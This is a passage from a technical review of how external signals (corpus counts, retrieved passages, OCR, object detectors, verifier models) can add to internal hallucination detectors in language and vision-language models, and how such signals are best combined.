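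An output's presence in the training corpus does not prove that it is correct. *HALoGEN* (2025) examined software packages that models hallucinated while writing code and found that, in one case, about 72% of them appeared in training corpora.

### Corpus counts as a trigger for retrieval

Some systems use corpus counts to decide when to search for information. *QuCo-RAG* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) searches before the model answers if the entities in the question are rare in a 4-trillion-token corpus. It then checks each sentence the model writes and searches again if the sentence links two names that never occur near each other in the corpus.

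On 2WikiMultihopQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, OLMo-2-7B gave exactly correct answers to 20.1% of them without searching and 23.7% with one search per question. Accuracy was 25.3% with SeaKR, which uses the model's internal states to decide when to search, and 32.7% with QuCo-RAG.

The methods in this comparison differ in how they search as well as in whether they use an external prior or internal features. QuCo-RAG searched 2.6 times per question and SeaKR 1.4 times. QuCo-RAG also leaves the suspect answer out of its search query, whereas some of the competing methods searched for the wrong name and found irrelevant pages. Better searches could account for part of the gain, even if the two triggers detected errors equally well.

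The results by entity frequency are more informative. When the entities in a question never occurred in the corpus, the model was right 12.8% of the time without searching. Two methods that trigger a search based on token probability or entropy scored 11.1% and 12.2%, despite searching about once per question, while QuCo-RAG scored 22.8%. For entities with 51 to 100 occurrences, the entropy-based method scored slightly higher than QuCo-RAG (36.4% against 34.8%), but this group had only 66 questions.

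Among questions that OLMo had answered incorrectly, Min and colleagues found that the co-occurrence test flagged 95 of 183 hallucinated sentences (52%) on HotpotQA and 95 of 202 (47%) on 2WikiMultihopQA. In most of the missed sentences, the two names occurred together in the corpus, but the model had stated the wrong relation between them. For example, "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" would pass the test. Requiring the claim itself to occur in the corpus raised detection to 81% and 77%, but increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%. The sample came only from wrong answers, so it can't provide a false-alarm rate.

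In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG*, Marina, Ivanov and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to decide whether Llama-3.1-8B should search. The classifiers used 27 external features (such as page views and corpus frequency), five measures of the model's uncertainty, or both. The table shows final-answer accuracy on two of their six question sets.

| Signals used to decide | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
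|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty measures | 63.8 | 50.2 |
| Page views | 63.2 | 49.8 |
| Corpus frequency | 63.2 | 49.8 |
| Uncertainty and all external features | 64.2 | 47.6 |

Marina and colleagues conclude that the external features are "more substitutive than complementary". They are right that the external features can replace the uncertainty measures with less computation, but the evidence for redundancy is weaker. Each set had 500 questions, so a difference of one percentage point is five questions. On Natural Questions, the classifier with every feature did worse than the ones with fewer, which suggests it used the extra features badly. The classifiers also predicted whether a search was needed, which differs from whether an answer is correct because a search doesn't help if it finds nothing useful.

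### How a passage becomes a support score

Unlike a frequency count, retrieved text can contain the fact in question. Detectors usually check a statement against a retrieved passage with an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that the passage implies the statement. *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* (2026), for example, uses 1 minus this probability as a risk score. If the passage says that the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941, a statement that it entered in 1942 should get a high risk score.

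A language model can also label each claim as supported, contradicted, or lacking enough information. The third label matters because a low support score can mean that the passage either contradicts the answer or is about something else.

Retrieved text can supply facts that the model never learned, including events after its training ended. This helps most where self-checking is weakest. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) found that models caught more of their own hallucinations on subjects they had more knowledge of. A second model may lack the same facts as the first, but a search can find them if they are written down somewhere.

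### Missing, outdated and misleading passages

The value of a support score depends on how often the search succeeds. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, an internal alarm flags 70% of the wrong ones and 20% of the right ones. Suppose a passage check flags 90% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones, and its flags are independent of the alarm's within each group. The check adds 0.43 bits of information to the alarm, about five times as much as prior B did. If the search finds a relevant passage for only a random half of the answers, the check adds half as much, about 0.21 bits.

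Kandpal and colleagues found that models with access to retrieved text still did somewhat worse on facts that few documents mention. Real searches are therefore more likely to fail on the rare facts that models tend to get wrong. A failed search can be a mild warning about an answer, but it is much less informative than a passage that contradicts the answer.

*Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) uses the model's internal uncertainty when the search finds too little evidence. It reports consistent gains from combining internal uncertainty with retrieved evidence, and concludes that the two "operate in orthogonal feature spaces". The gains show only that neither signal makes the other redundant, which can be true even when the two overlap heavily.

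Retrieved text can also be outdated. A page written before an election may fully support the name of the previous office-holder. Corpus counts have the same weakness, and Min and colleagues note that a corpus from 2024 can't verify sports results from 2025.

Passages can also mention the right names without answering the question. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 documents that mentioned both the question entity and the correct answer. Only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. An entailment model should give low support scores to the remaining 40%, even though the answer is correct.

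Poor search results can also mislead the answering model. In Min and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 answered 40.1% of HotpotQA questions exactly correctly without searching and 8.9% with its built-in web search. They suggest that noisy results partly caused the drop. In Marina and colleagues' tests, Llama's accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 63.6% to 61.0% when it always received retrieved text.

### When the answering model has already read the passage

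Many systems put retrieved text in the prompt before the model answers, so the model's hidden states may already reflect what the text says. A support score computed from the same text then helps mainly by supplying a comparison between the text and the answer that a probe on those states misses.

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* is one of the few studies that report results for hidden states, outside features and both together. Its outside features include comparisons with a document given to the model. The combination did much better than hidden states alone but worse than outside features alone. However, the hidden-state baseline was weak, and outside features might have added less to a better probe.

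Two detectors of unsupported text can also complement each other. *Grounding Probes* (2026) blends LettuceDetect, which scores each token of a response, with a probe on the hidden states of a separate observer model. The blend scored 0.924, compared with 0.894 for the probe alone and 0.864 for LettuceDetect alone. The 95% interval for the blend's gain over LettuceDetect was 0.050 to 0.070. The probe's advantage over LettuceDetect was largest on summaries, where the probe scored 0.838 and LettuceDetect 0.746. But both signals come from outside the answering model, so the gain doesn't show what either would add to that model's own features.

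Tests of this kind usually label a response wrong if the supplied passage doesn't support it. A support score measures almost the same thing as that label, so it should predict the label well. It may be much worse at detecting false statements, because a response that repeats an error in the passage gets a high support score and is labeled right.

Suppose a search returns a page that wrongly gives 1942 as the year the United States entered World War II. A model that has read the page may copy the date, which will then pass a check against the same page. If the model had answered from memory, it might have said 1941, and the disagreement would have prompted someone to look. Checking for factual errors after a model has read a passage therefore requires a separate search, preferably one that finds a source with a different origin.

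## Does text read from an image add information?

A vision-language model takes both images and text as input, so it can answer questions about a photograph or a scanned page, but it sometimes misreads the text in an image. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a "50 mph" road sign as "60 mph". Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which converts the text in an image into characters, can read the sign separately and expose the mistake.

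OCR, unlike a web search, supplies evidence that was already in the model's input. It can still help if the model's image processing has lost small letters, or if a probe can't decode them from the hidden states.

### A gate on extracted text

Jiang and colleagues tested a gate on TextVQA, a set of questions about photographs that contain text. They built two simple predictors on training questions and then froze them. The direct predictor guesses an answer from the question and the kinds of object in the image. The copying predictor answers with text that OCR has extracted. On 5,000 other questions, the direct predictor had a soft accuracy of 8.4% and the copying predictor 15.4%. (Soft accuracy gives partial credit for an answer that only some of the human annotators gave.)

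Each controller chose between these two predictors for every question. Its loss is 1 minus its soft accuracy.

| Controller | Information used to choose | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always copy the extracted text | none | 0.8463 |
| Best partition router | features without OCR | 0.8445 |
| Learned controller | features without OCR | 0.8595 |
| Gate with a learned fallback | OCR confidence, then the other features | 0.8212 |

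The non-OCR features were the direct predictor's confidence, the question's length, some of the question's words, and the number and names of the object categories in the image. The gate used the extracted text when OCR confidence was high and the fallback otherwise. It reached a soft accuracy of 17.9%, 2.5 percentage points above always copying. A perfect router could have gained at most 8.4 points, the direct predictor's whole score, so the gate achieved at least about 30% of the possible gain.

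The learned controller did worse than always copying. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to missing information, since 5,000 questions should have been enough to train it. Missing information explains why the controller couldn't do much better than copying, but not why it did worse, because it could have learned to copy every time. The partition router used the same features and did slightly better than copying.

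The missing OCR confidence was also unusually relevant, because a controller that lacks it has to decide whether to trust a copied answer without knowing how clearly the software read the text. OCR confidence is in effect the copying predictor's own confidence, so it is external only to the other predictor.

The experiment therefore shows the value of giving a system evidence it lacked. It doesn't show that OCR adds information to a language model's internal features, because neither predictor was a large language model and there were no hidden states to read. Jiang and colleagues present TextVQA as a realistic case in which the prior and the other features partly overlap, unlike in their simulation. But question length is a poor predictor of whether a sign is legible, so the overlap was probably small. Like the simulation, the test is also limited because no learned controller received the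 prior.

### Human explanations as an oracle

The other test used a real vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which correctly answered 83.1% of 1,145 questions from A-OKVQA, a dataset whose questions about photographs require outside knowledge. The controllers had 39 features, including token probabilities, agreement among ten samples and the model's check of its own answer. Some came from the larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B, such as whether it gave the same answer, so the baseline already contained what this report calls an external prior, though it didn't contain hidden states.

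The additional signal came from three explanations, or rationales, that people had written for each question. The gate checked whether any content word in the model's answer also appeared in a rationale. If so, it gave the answer. Otherwise, a partition router with four groups chose what to do. The published rates imply these counts:

| Word from the answer in a rationale? | Right answers | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
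|---|---|---|---|
| yes (70.4% of questions) | 761 | 45 | 94.4% |
| no (29.6%) | 190 | 149 | 56.0% |

Treating a missing match as a warning flags 77% of the wrong answers and leaves 80% of the right ones unflagged. The AUROC of a yes-or-no signal is the average of those two rates, which gives 0.784. The 39 features had an AUROC of 0.874, so the rationale check was the weaker signal on its own. Yet the loss was 0.3554 with the gate, compared with 0.3805 for the best learned controller without rationales. This loss penalizes wrong answers, claims that the image doesn't support, and, to a small degree, computation.

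The gain depends somewhat on the baseline. In a separate check, Jiang and colleagues built a partition router from a shallow decision tree, without rationales, that scored 0.3742. The gate's advantage over this router is 0.0188, down from 0.0251.

People wrote the rationales to explain the correct answers, so the rationales leak the label and aren't a usable prior. Jiang and colleagues call the experiment an oracle for this reason and leave it out of their main comparison. It confirms that a signal with a lower AUROC can improve a system that already has a signal with a higher one, but it isn't evidence that any label-free signal does. It also doesn't set an upper limit for label-free priors, because the check missed 45 wrong answers and a good search or a clear scan could miss fewer.

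### Why learned controllers gained less from the rationales

Jiang and colleagues also gave the rationales to learned controllers, in three forms.

| Controller | Rationale information | Features | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | none | 39 | 0.3805 |
| Boosted trees | one match feature | 40 | 0.3749 |
| Boosted trees | several measures of word overlap | 45 | 0.3737 |
| Boosted trees | weights for 200 words | 239 | 0.3847 |
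| Fixed gate with a partition router | the match rule | – | 0.3554 |

An ideal controller with the match feature would do at least as well as the gate, because it could copy the gate's rule. The shortfall must therefore come from learning. The training data were limited, with only about 155 wrong answers among the 916 questions in each training fold. The version with 200 word weights added more features than there were wrong answers to learn from, and it did worse than the controller without rationales.

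The gate's designers didn't need to estimate a weight for its prior. They already knew that a match was a good sign, because people had written the rationales to support the correct answers. A controller trained on labelled examples has to learn this while also weighing 39 other features and choosing among four actions.

However, the comparison between gates and learning is confounded because the classifiers also differed. The gate's fallback was a partition router, while the controllers that saw rationales were boosted trees. The shallow tree that scored 0.3742 without rationales matched the best of those controllers. The choice of classifier therefore affected the loss about as much as access to the rationales did.

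### Extracted text and token probabilities

*Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) tested OCR against a stronger baseline. GPT-4o extracted values such as tax numbers and addresses from invoices and got 26.6% of them wrong. A separate OCR system supplied features such as its confidence in the relevant text and whether GPT-4o's value appeared anywhere on the page. Kumar trained the same type of classifier on different groups of features and tested each version on 267 values.

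| Signals | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Average token log-probability, untrained | 0.705 |
| Token probabilities, trained classifier | 0.880 |
| OCR features, trained classifier | 0.896 |
| Everything except a second GPT-4o reading | 0.911 |
| Everything | 0.928 |

Training a classifier on the token probabilities and the type of field, without OCR, produced most of OCR's large apparent gain over the untrained score. A classifier that used OCR features and everything else from the first reading scored 0.031 higher than this trained baseline. But its inputs also included the position and sharpness of the text, and Kumar reports no classifier that combines only token probabilities and OCR, so OCR's own contribution is unclear. The test set had only 71 wrong values, which gives each AUROC a standard error of roughly 0.02 to 0.03. Even so, this is better evidence than TextVQA, because the answers came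 from a capable model and the baseline used its token probabilities.

### Would the gain survive a hidden-state probe?

GPT-4o is closed, so Kumar could not read its hidden states. Yao and colleagues trained hidden-state probes to detect reading errors, but they added no OCR signal. Neither study shows whether OCR would improve a probe, though together they show how hard that would be.

Yao and colleagues measured how often each detector correctly chose to give or withhold an answer on four sets of questions about text in images and videos. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vote among probes on five layers averaged 0.750, compared with 0.669 for token probability and 0.722 for a vision-language model trained as a judge. The probes also worked on artificial problems that they had not seen in training, including blurred and covered text. Hidden states therefore already contain some of the information that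 low OCR confidence would provide, namely that the text is hard to read.

The baseline can be even stronger. In *HALP* (2026), by Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, probes on some vision-language models predicted hallucinations with an AUROC of up to 0.93 before the models generated any tokens.

OCR might help more when a probe is used on data unlike its training data. A Qwen probe that Yao and colleagues trained on a set of charts, maps and web pages scored 0.763 on that set but averaged 0.537 on the other three sets. Agreement among samples, which needs no trained probe, averaged 0.680 on those three.

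Other researchers have put the extracted text into the model's prompt alongside the image. These experiments test whether OCR improves answers, not whether it detects errors, but the results suggest that much of the extracted text is redundant. *FAU at ImageCLEF 2026 Task on Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) found no improvement for two Qwen3-VL models. It suggests that strong models already read most of the text, and that OCR adds duplicated fragments and broken symbols. *OCR or Not?* (2026) likewise reports that high-capacity models often do as well or better with the image alone.

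The format of the text also matters. In *Structured Attention Matters to Multimodal LLMs in Document Understanding* (2025), raw OCR text lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on long documents from 0.389 to 0.370, while text that preserved the layout of tables raised it to 0.435.

But extracted text that is redundant in a prompt could still help warn of errors. In *Text, Pixels, or Both?*, Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues (2026) asked four commercial models each question twice, once with page images and once with extracted text. Exactly one of the two answers was right on 19% to 25% of questions. The table shows results for a company's support articles when the models received only the relevant pages.

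| Model | Right from images | Right from text | Exactly one right | Right from both inputs together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.7% | 63.9% | 22.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.1% | 61.8% | 20.4% | 73.6% |

For GPT-5.4, these figures imply that the text version was right on about 30% of the questions that the image version got wrong. For Gemini, it was right on only about 16%, which fits with the lack of benefit from giving Gemini both inputs. Flagging every question where the two answers differ would therefore catch at least that share of each model's image errors, but it would also flag about a fifth of each model's right answers. Pottanigari and colleagues didn't compare this disagreement with any internal signal.

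### Object detectors

When the error is an object that isn't in the picture, an object detector can do the job that OCR does for text. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, a 2025 paper, takes the objects that a model mentions and looks for each one with three systems. It combines their confidence scores using logistic regression:

log-odds that the object is present = −1.73 + 2.67 · YOLO + 1.61 · Grounding DINO + 2.27 · TagCLIP

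The estimated chance that the object is present is 15% if all three scores are 0 and 97% if all three are 0.8. The formula contains nothing from the model that described the image, so it can't show what the detectors add to that model's features.

Those features can be very informative. In *CLOSE*, a model's stated confidence that an object is present had an overall AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95, and adding hidden states raised this to between 0.92 and 0.96. However, the models answered "yes" when asked about 38% to 56% of the objects they had hallucinated. An object detector would add the most information in these cases, but *CLOSE* doesn't test one.

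Many published internal detectors would be too weak a baseline for such a test. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that hallucinated objects tend to come late in a description. A word's position, divided by the length of the description, had an average AUROC of 0.805 across six models. The best of seven internal detectors averaged 0.813, and several of the seven relied partly on position rather than the image. *HaloProbe* (2026) combines internal features with features it calls external, but its prior uses a word's position and repetition, not an object detector.

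Two entries in SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition to mark hallucinated passages in answers about images, combined hidden-state classifiers with vision-language models acting as judges. The classifiers read the hidden states of a separate model, so both signals were external. In *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues (2026) found no overall gain from adding the classifiers to a committee of judges, because the classifiers' errors were too similar to the judges'. *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) combined a small hidden-state detector with a judge of about 400 billion parameters. This raised the average correlation with human annotations by 0.033 over the small detector alone. The classifiers may have added less to the committee because it already had five judges.

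## How should an external prior be combined with an internal detector?

A prior that carries new information can still make a detector worse if the rule for combining the two is based on a false assumption. The table lists what each main rule assumes and what it needs labelled answers for.

| Rule | What it assumes | What needs labels |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the odds | the signals are independent given correctness | each signal's hit and false-alarm rates, which can come from separate data |
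| Multiply a balanced classifier's odds by the prior's | new data resemble the training data | both models, trained on answers with both signals recorded |
| Stacking | a weighted sum of the scores is adequate | the weights, fitted on answers with both signals recorded |
| Fixed gate | a confident prior is more reliable than the fallback | the direction of the prior and a check on the cut-offs |
| Verify only uncertain answers | a check adds little when the model is confident | the thresholds |
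| Infer accuracies from agreement | the signals' errors are independent | nothing |

### Multiplying odds

If an answer has probability p of being wrong, the odds of an error are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, a signal multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal occurs with wrong answers than with right ones. In the running example, 30% of answers are wrong, so the odds start at 0.43. The alarm sounds on 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 3.5. When it sounds, the odds rise to 1.5, a probability of 0.60. Prior B flags 60% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, a ratio of 3. When both signals fire, the odds are 4.5 and the probability of an error is 0.82.

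This matches the exact figure from earlier because B's flags are independent of the alarm, given whether the answer is correct. When this independence holds, a user can measure the two ratios on different sets of answers.

Treating prior A, the exact copy of the alarm, in the same way multiplies the odds of error by 3.5 twice, to 5.25, which gives a probability of 0.84 instead of 0.60. The absence of an alarm also counts twice, so an answer with no alarm appears to have a 6% chance of being wrong when the true chance is 14%. The average log loss is 0.843 bits, compared with 0.717 for the alarm alone and 0.881 for no signal, so counting the alarm twice loses about three quarters of its information. The order of the answers doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.75 and doesn't reveal the double counting.

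The rule that works for any pair of signals is

odds(error | X, Z) = odds(error) × LR(X) × LR(Z | X)

LR(X) is the likelihood ratio of the internal signal. LR(Z | X) is how often the prior's value occurs among wrong answers divided by how often it occurs among right answers with the same internal signal. It is 1 for the copied alarm, which leaves the probability at 0.60, and 3 for a flag from B. Estimating it requires labelled answers with both signals recorded. Stacking also accounts for overlap between the signals, because it fits the weights of both scores together and so gives a duplicated score no extra influence.

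### Estimating the second ratio: HaloProbe

*HaloProbe*, published in April 2026, estimates a conditional ratio of this kind, with the two signals in the opposite order. It looks for objects that a vision-language model mentions in a caption but that are not in the image. Its internal features are attention weights and token scores. Its external features are the word's position in the caption, the number of times the caption has mentioned the object, and whether this is the first mention. These external features come from the caption itself rather than an outside source, but the method would work the same way with a verifier's surprise or a corpus count.

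The captions also show why the ratio has to be conditional. In captions from LLaVA-1.5-7B, hallucinated objects receive at least as much image attention as real ones at most positions. Averaged over whole captions, they receive less, because attention to the image falls as a caption goes on and hallucinated objects tend to come late. A detector that multiplied the overall ratio for attention by the ratio for position would count lateness twice. It would also often treat low attention as evidence of hallucination at positions where it is evidence of a real object.

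The method has three steps. Let X be the internal features and Z the external ones.

1. Resample the training data so that, at every setting of Z, half of the mentions are correct and half are hallucinated. Train a classifier f(X, Z) on these data to estimate the probability that a mention is correct.
2. Train a second model, g(Z), to estimate the same probability from the external features alone, on data in their natural proportions.
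3. Multiply the odds from the two models.

Resampling changes how many correct and hallucinated mentions there are at each setting of Z, but it leaves the typical internal features of each kind unchanged. In the balanced data, the odds before seeing X are 1. The classifier's odds are therefore the likelihood ratio of the internal features at that setting:

f/(1 − f) = P(X | correct, Z) / P(X | hallucinated, Z)

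The odds before seeing X in the natural data are g/(1 − g). Multiplying the two and converting back to a probability gives

P(correct | X, Z) = fg / (fg + (1 − f)(1 − g))

Suppose 90% of mentions at a given position and repetition count are correct, so g is 0.9, but the internal features suggest an error, so f is 0.2. Multiplying the two odds gives 9 × 0.25 = 2.25, so the mention has a 69% chance of being correct.

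The derivation holds even if X and Z are not independent. If Z is the copied alarm, g after an alarm is 0.40, the true share of right answers. Every answer in that group also has X = alarm, so the balanced classifier cannot use X to tell right answers from wrong ones and returns 0.5. Its odds are therefore 1, and the result stays at 0.40.

On LLaVA's captions, *HaloProbe* reached 90.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.935. The best earlier method reported an AUROC of 0.902 on a different random sample of the same image collection. The paper replaced each group of features with random noise to measure how much that group contributed.

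| Features left intact | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Internal and external | 0.935 |
| Internal only | 0.921 |
| External only | 0.817 |
| Neither | 0.501 |

The external features do well alone, but adding them to the internal features raises the score by only 0.014, enough to correct about 18% of the pairs that the internal features misrank. A single classifier trained on all the features in the ordinary way scored 0.922. Splitting the task in two therefore improved the score about as much as adding the external features did.

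The external features made a larger difference when the detector was used to correct captions. With the full method, 19.4% of captions still contained a hallucinated object, compared with 25.8% with the single classifier and 36.1% without the external features. These figures are averages over three ways of generating and correcting the text.

Balanced training also helped when the usual pattern was reversed. The paper tested this with hallucinated objects that appear early in captions and real objects that appear late. The full method got 62.3% right, compared with 52.7% for an ordinary classifier and about 50% for guessing. The full method's score is still poor, partly because g is misleading on such cases.

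Computing g for a new caption takes no labels, but fitting it does. The labels come from CHAIR, a program that compares the objects in a caption with people's annotations of the image. A user whose model writes shorter captions, or hallucinates less often, would have to fit g again. That should take few labels, since g has only two inputs, compared with 4,102 for f. The user can keep f unchanged only if the internal features still look the same within each group.

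### Checking only the uncertain answers

The rules so far all use the prior for every answer, which takes a lot of computation when the prior is a large verifier. Checking a 7-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion-parameter one adds about ten times the original computation. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) try to reduce this overhead in *Verify when Uncertain*.

To estimate how much a verifier could contribute, they first trained a small neural network on the pairwise agreements among a model's own samples, to approximate the best result that any self-consistency method could reach. Existing methods were already close to this ceiling. Adding the verifier's samples raised it, even when the verifier was weaker than the model it checked. A weighted average of two disagreement scores, one within the model and one between the models, came close to the new ceiling if the weight was well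 chosen, so a more elaborate way of combining the scores would have gained little.

Their cheaper method works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers from the model and measure how much they disagree in meaning.
2. If disagreement is below a threshold t₁, accept the answer. If it is above a higher threshold t*, flag the answer.
3. Otherwise, sample ten answers from the verifier, measure how much they disagree with the model's, and flag the answer if that disagreement reaches a third threshold, t₂.

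This reverses the order of the fixed gate, because the internal signal classifies the answers where it is confident and the prior alone classifies the middle band that remains. The user sets the width of that band according to how many verifier calls they are willing to make. Choosing the thresholds requires labels, and Xue and colleagues used 400 validation answers marked by GPT-4. The thresholds transferred well to other questions from the same set.

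The table shows the share of answers that had to go to the verifier, Llama-3-70B, to obtain most of the possible gain in AUROC, averaged over the models being checked.

| Question set | Largest gain in AUROC | Calls for 70% of the gain | Calls for 95% of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 0.1 | 48.5% | 86.5% |
| TriviaQA | 0.1 | 43.0% | 78.5% |
| Natural Questions | 0.07 | 39.5% | 72.0% |

Keeping 95% of the gain saves only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. Many of the mistakes that a verifier can fix are therefore probably among answers where the samples mostly agree or mostly disagree. If nearly all of them were in the uncertain middle, a small share of the calls would have been enough.

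Self-consistent errors are the clearest case. Their disagreement score is close to zero, so they pass at step 2 and never reach the verifier, which means a better verifier wouldn't help. Lowering t₁ to zero would send them to the verifier, but it would also send every correct answer that the model repeats consistently, and much of the saving in verifier calls would be lost.

### When is confidence enough?

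Letting confident errors through can still be the best use of a limited budget. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, work out when. They study cascades, in which a cheap model handles every input and passes some of them to an expensive one. The best rule passes on an input x when

P(second model right | x) − P(first model right | x) > c

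where c is the cost of a call, measured against the cost of a mistake. A rule based on the first model's confidence uses only the second term. They prove that the two rules give the same trade-off between accuracy and calls if they rank the inputs in the same order. This is the case, for example, when the second model is equally likely to be right on every input.

An invented example applies this to error detection. A detector accepts answers when agreement among the samples is high or moderate and flags them when it is low. When the verifier is called, its verdict replaces the detector's. The even verifier judges 90% of answers correctly in every row, while the uneven one judges 99% correctly in the top row and 65% in the others.

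| Agreement among samples | Answers | Wrong answers | Detector's mistakes | Mistakes avoided per 100 calls, even verifier | Mistakes avoided per 100 calls, uneven verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 9 |
| Middle | 300 | 120 | 120 | 30 | 5 |
| Low | 200 | 130 | 70 | 25 | 0 |

With the even verifier, calls should go to the middle row first. Calls on the top row would introduce as many mistakes as they removed, so it makes sense to leave the 50 confident errors alone. With the uneven verifier, calls are best used on the top row, but a rule that checks only uncertain answers never makes any there. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models was most informative among the most consistent answers, which suggests that some real verifiers are uneven in this way.

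The proof also relies on the true probability that the first model is right, and measured confidence can differ from that probability. For example, if confidence is measured by agreement among samples, a well-known fact and an error the model repeats in every sample both get a perfect score. A user can't use that score to decide which of them to check, even with a perfect verifier.

Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a general image classifier with a specialist trained on every dog picture in a large collection but only 2% or 4% of the other pictures. When images were passed on because the general classifier had low confidence, the specialist received many that it was bad at. A small network that read the general classifier's output probabilities learned to pass on mainly dogs, which gave better accuracy for the same number of calls to the specialist. The same approach helped when some labels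 were random and when the test data had a different mix of classes from the training data. But it requires labelled examples on which both models have been run, and one version overfitted badly when the specialist's errors were harder to predict. All the models were image classifiers, so the result only suggests how a learned trigger might work for language models.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

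Even without labels, a user can learn something from how often several signals agree. Suppose an internal detector, a verifier and a check against retrieved text each classify the same answers as right or wrong. Let Y be +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let v be a signal's verdict, coded the same way. The product vY is +1 when the verdict is correct and −1 when it is mistaken, so its average, a, is twice the signal's accuracy minus 1.

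Nobody can compute a without labels, because it involves Y. But Y² is always 1, so for any two signals

v₁v₂ = (v₁Y)(v₂Y)

The left side needs no labels. If the two signals make their mistakes independently, the average of the right side is the product of the two averages, a₁a₂. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Three-rious*, use three signals to get three such equations. Suppose the average products are

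- a₁a₂ = 0.48
- a₁a₃ = 0.40
- a₂a₃ = 0.30

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.64, so a₁ is 0.8. The other two are then 0.6 and 0.5. The accuracies, (1 + a)/2, are 0.90, 0.80 and 0.75. Given an estimate of how many answers are wrong overall, the user can combine the verdicts by multiplying odds, with likelihood ratios of 9, 4 and 3.

The equations have a second solution in which all three signs are negative and the accuracies are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25. To rule it out, the user has to assume that the signals are better than chance. The derivation also assumes that each signal is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. The alarm in the running example breaks this assumption, because it classifies 80% of right answers correctly but only 70% of wrong ones. Two signals that are both more accurate on right answers tend to be correct together, even if neither influences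 the other.

The idea comes from medical records. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer misrecords a patient's answer when the true answer is unknown. Their algorithm alternates between using the current error rates to estimate the probability of each possible true answer and using those probabilities to update the error rates. It can give an observer different error rates for different true answers, so the error rates don't need to be symmetric. Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, replaced the repeated updates with direct calculations from the covariances of the classifiers' outputs, taken in pairs and triples.

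Researchers in weak supervision, who train models on labels from rough rules and other noisy sources, later adopted the same methods. Fu and colleagues developed the three-signal calculation for weak supervision and found it 170 times faster on average than earlier methods on simple problems. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) applies weak supervision to verifiers that judge language model responses. Ten yes-or-no verifiers can produce 1,024 different combinations of verdicts, which is too many to estimate separately. The paper assumes that the verifiers are independent given whether the response is correct, so it needs only two rates for each verifier.

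### How shared errors inflate the estimates

Language models often make the same mistakes, and an estimate based on agreement counts these shared mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Suppose an internal detector and a prior are each 80% accurate, and a third signal with independent errors is 75% accurate. The true values of a are then 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5. The table shows how the three-signal estimates change as the detector and the prior share more errors.

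| Error correlation, detector and prior | Average product of their verdicts | Estimated accuracy of each | Estimated accuracy of the third signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| 1 (exact copy) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

If the detector and the prior are exact copies of each other, both look perfect. The prior then appears to be the best signal available even though it adds nothing, while the only independent signal appears to be the worst.

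The middle row uses a realistic figure. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.39 among nine leading models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had each labelled. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of independent votes that would be equally informative is

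k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

which here is 9/4.13, or about 2.2. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Some of the test items were ones that people disagree about, so part of the overlap may reflect debatable labels.

The inflated accuracies cause further error when the user multiplies odds. Suppose that 30% of answers are wrong, the correlation is 0.39, and the detector and the prior both flag an answer. The true probability of an error is 0.75. If the user treats the two flags as independent but uses the correct accuracy of 0.80, the result is 0.87. With the estimated accuracy of 0.89, it is 0.97. If the third signal indicates that the answer is right, the true probability of an error falls to about 0.49, but the combined estimate is still 0.93.

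Estimates from real models go wrong in the same direction. Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate a ceiling on how often two models accept the same false claim. On claims about film reviews, the measured rate exceeded the estimated ceiling for most pairs of models. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overstates the accuracy of weaker models, because it marks a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one.

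### Can a better model of the overlap replace labels?

Three signals give three average pairwise products, just enough to solve for their three accuracies. If two signals have correlated errors, that correlation is a fourth unknown, and three products are too few. Six signals give fifteen products for six accuracies, which leaves room to estimate some error correlations as well.

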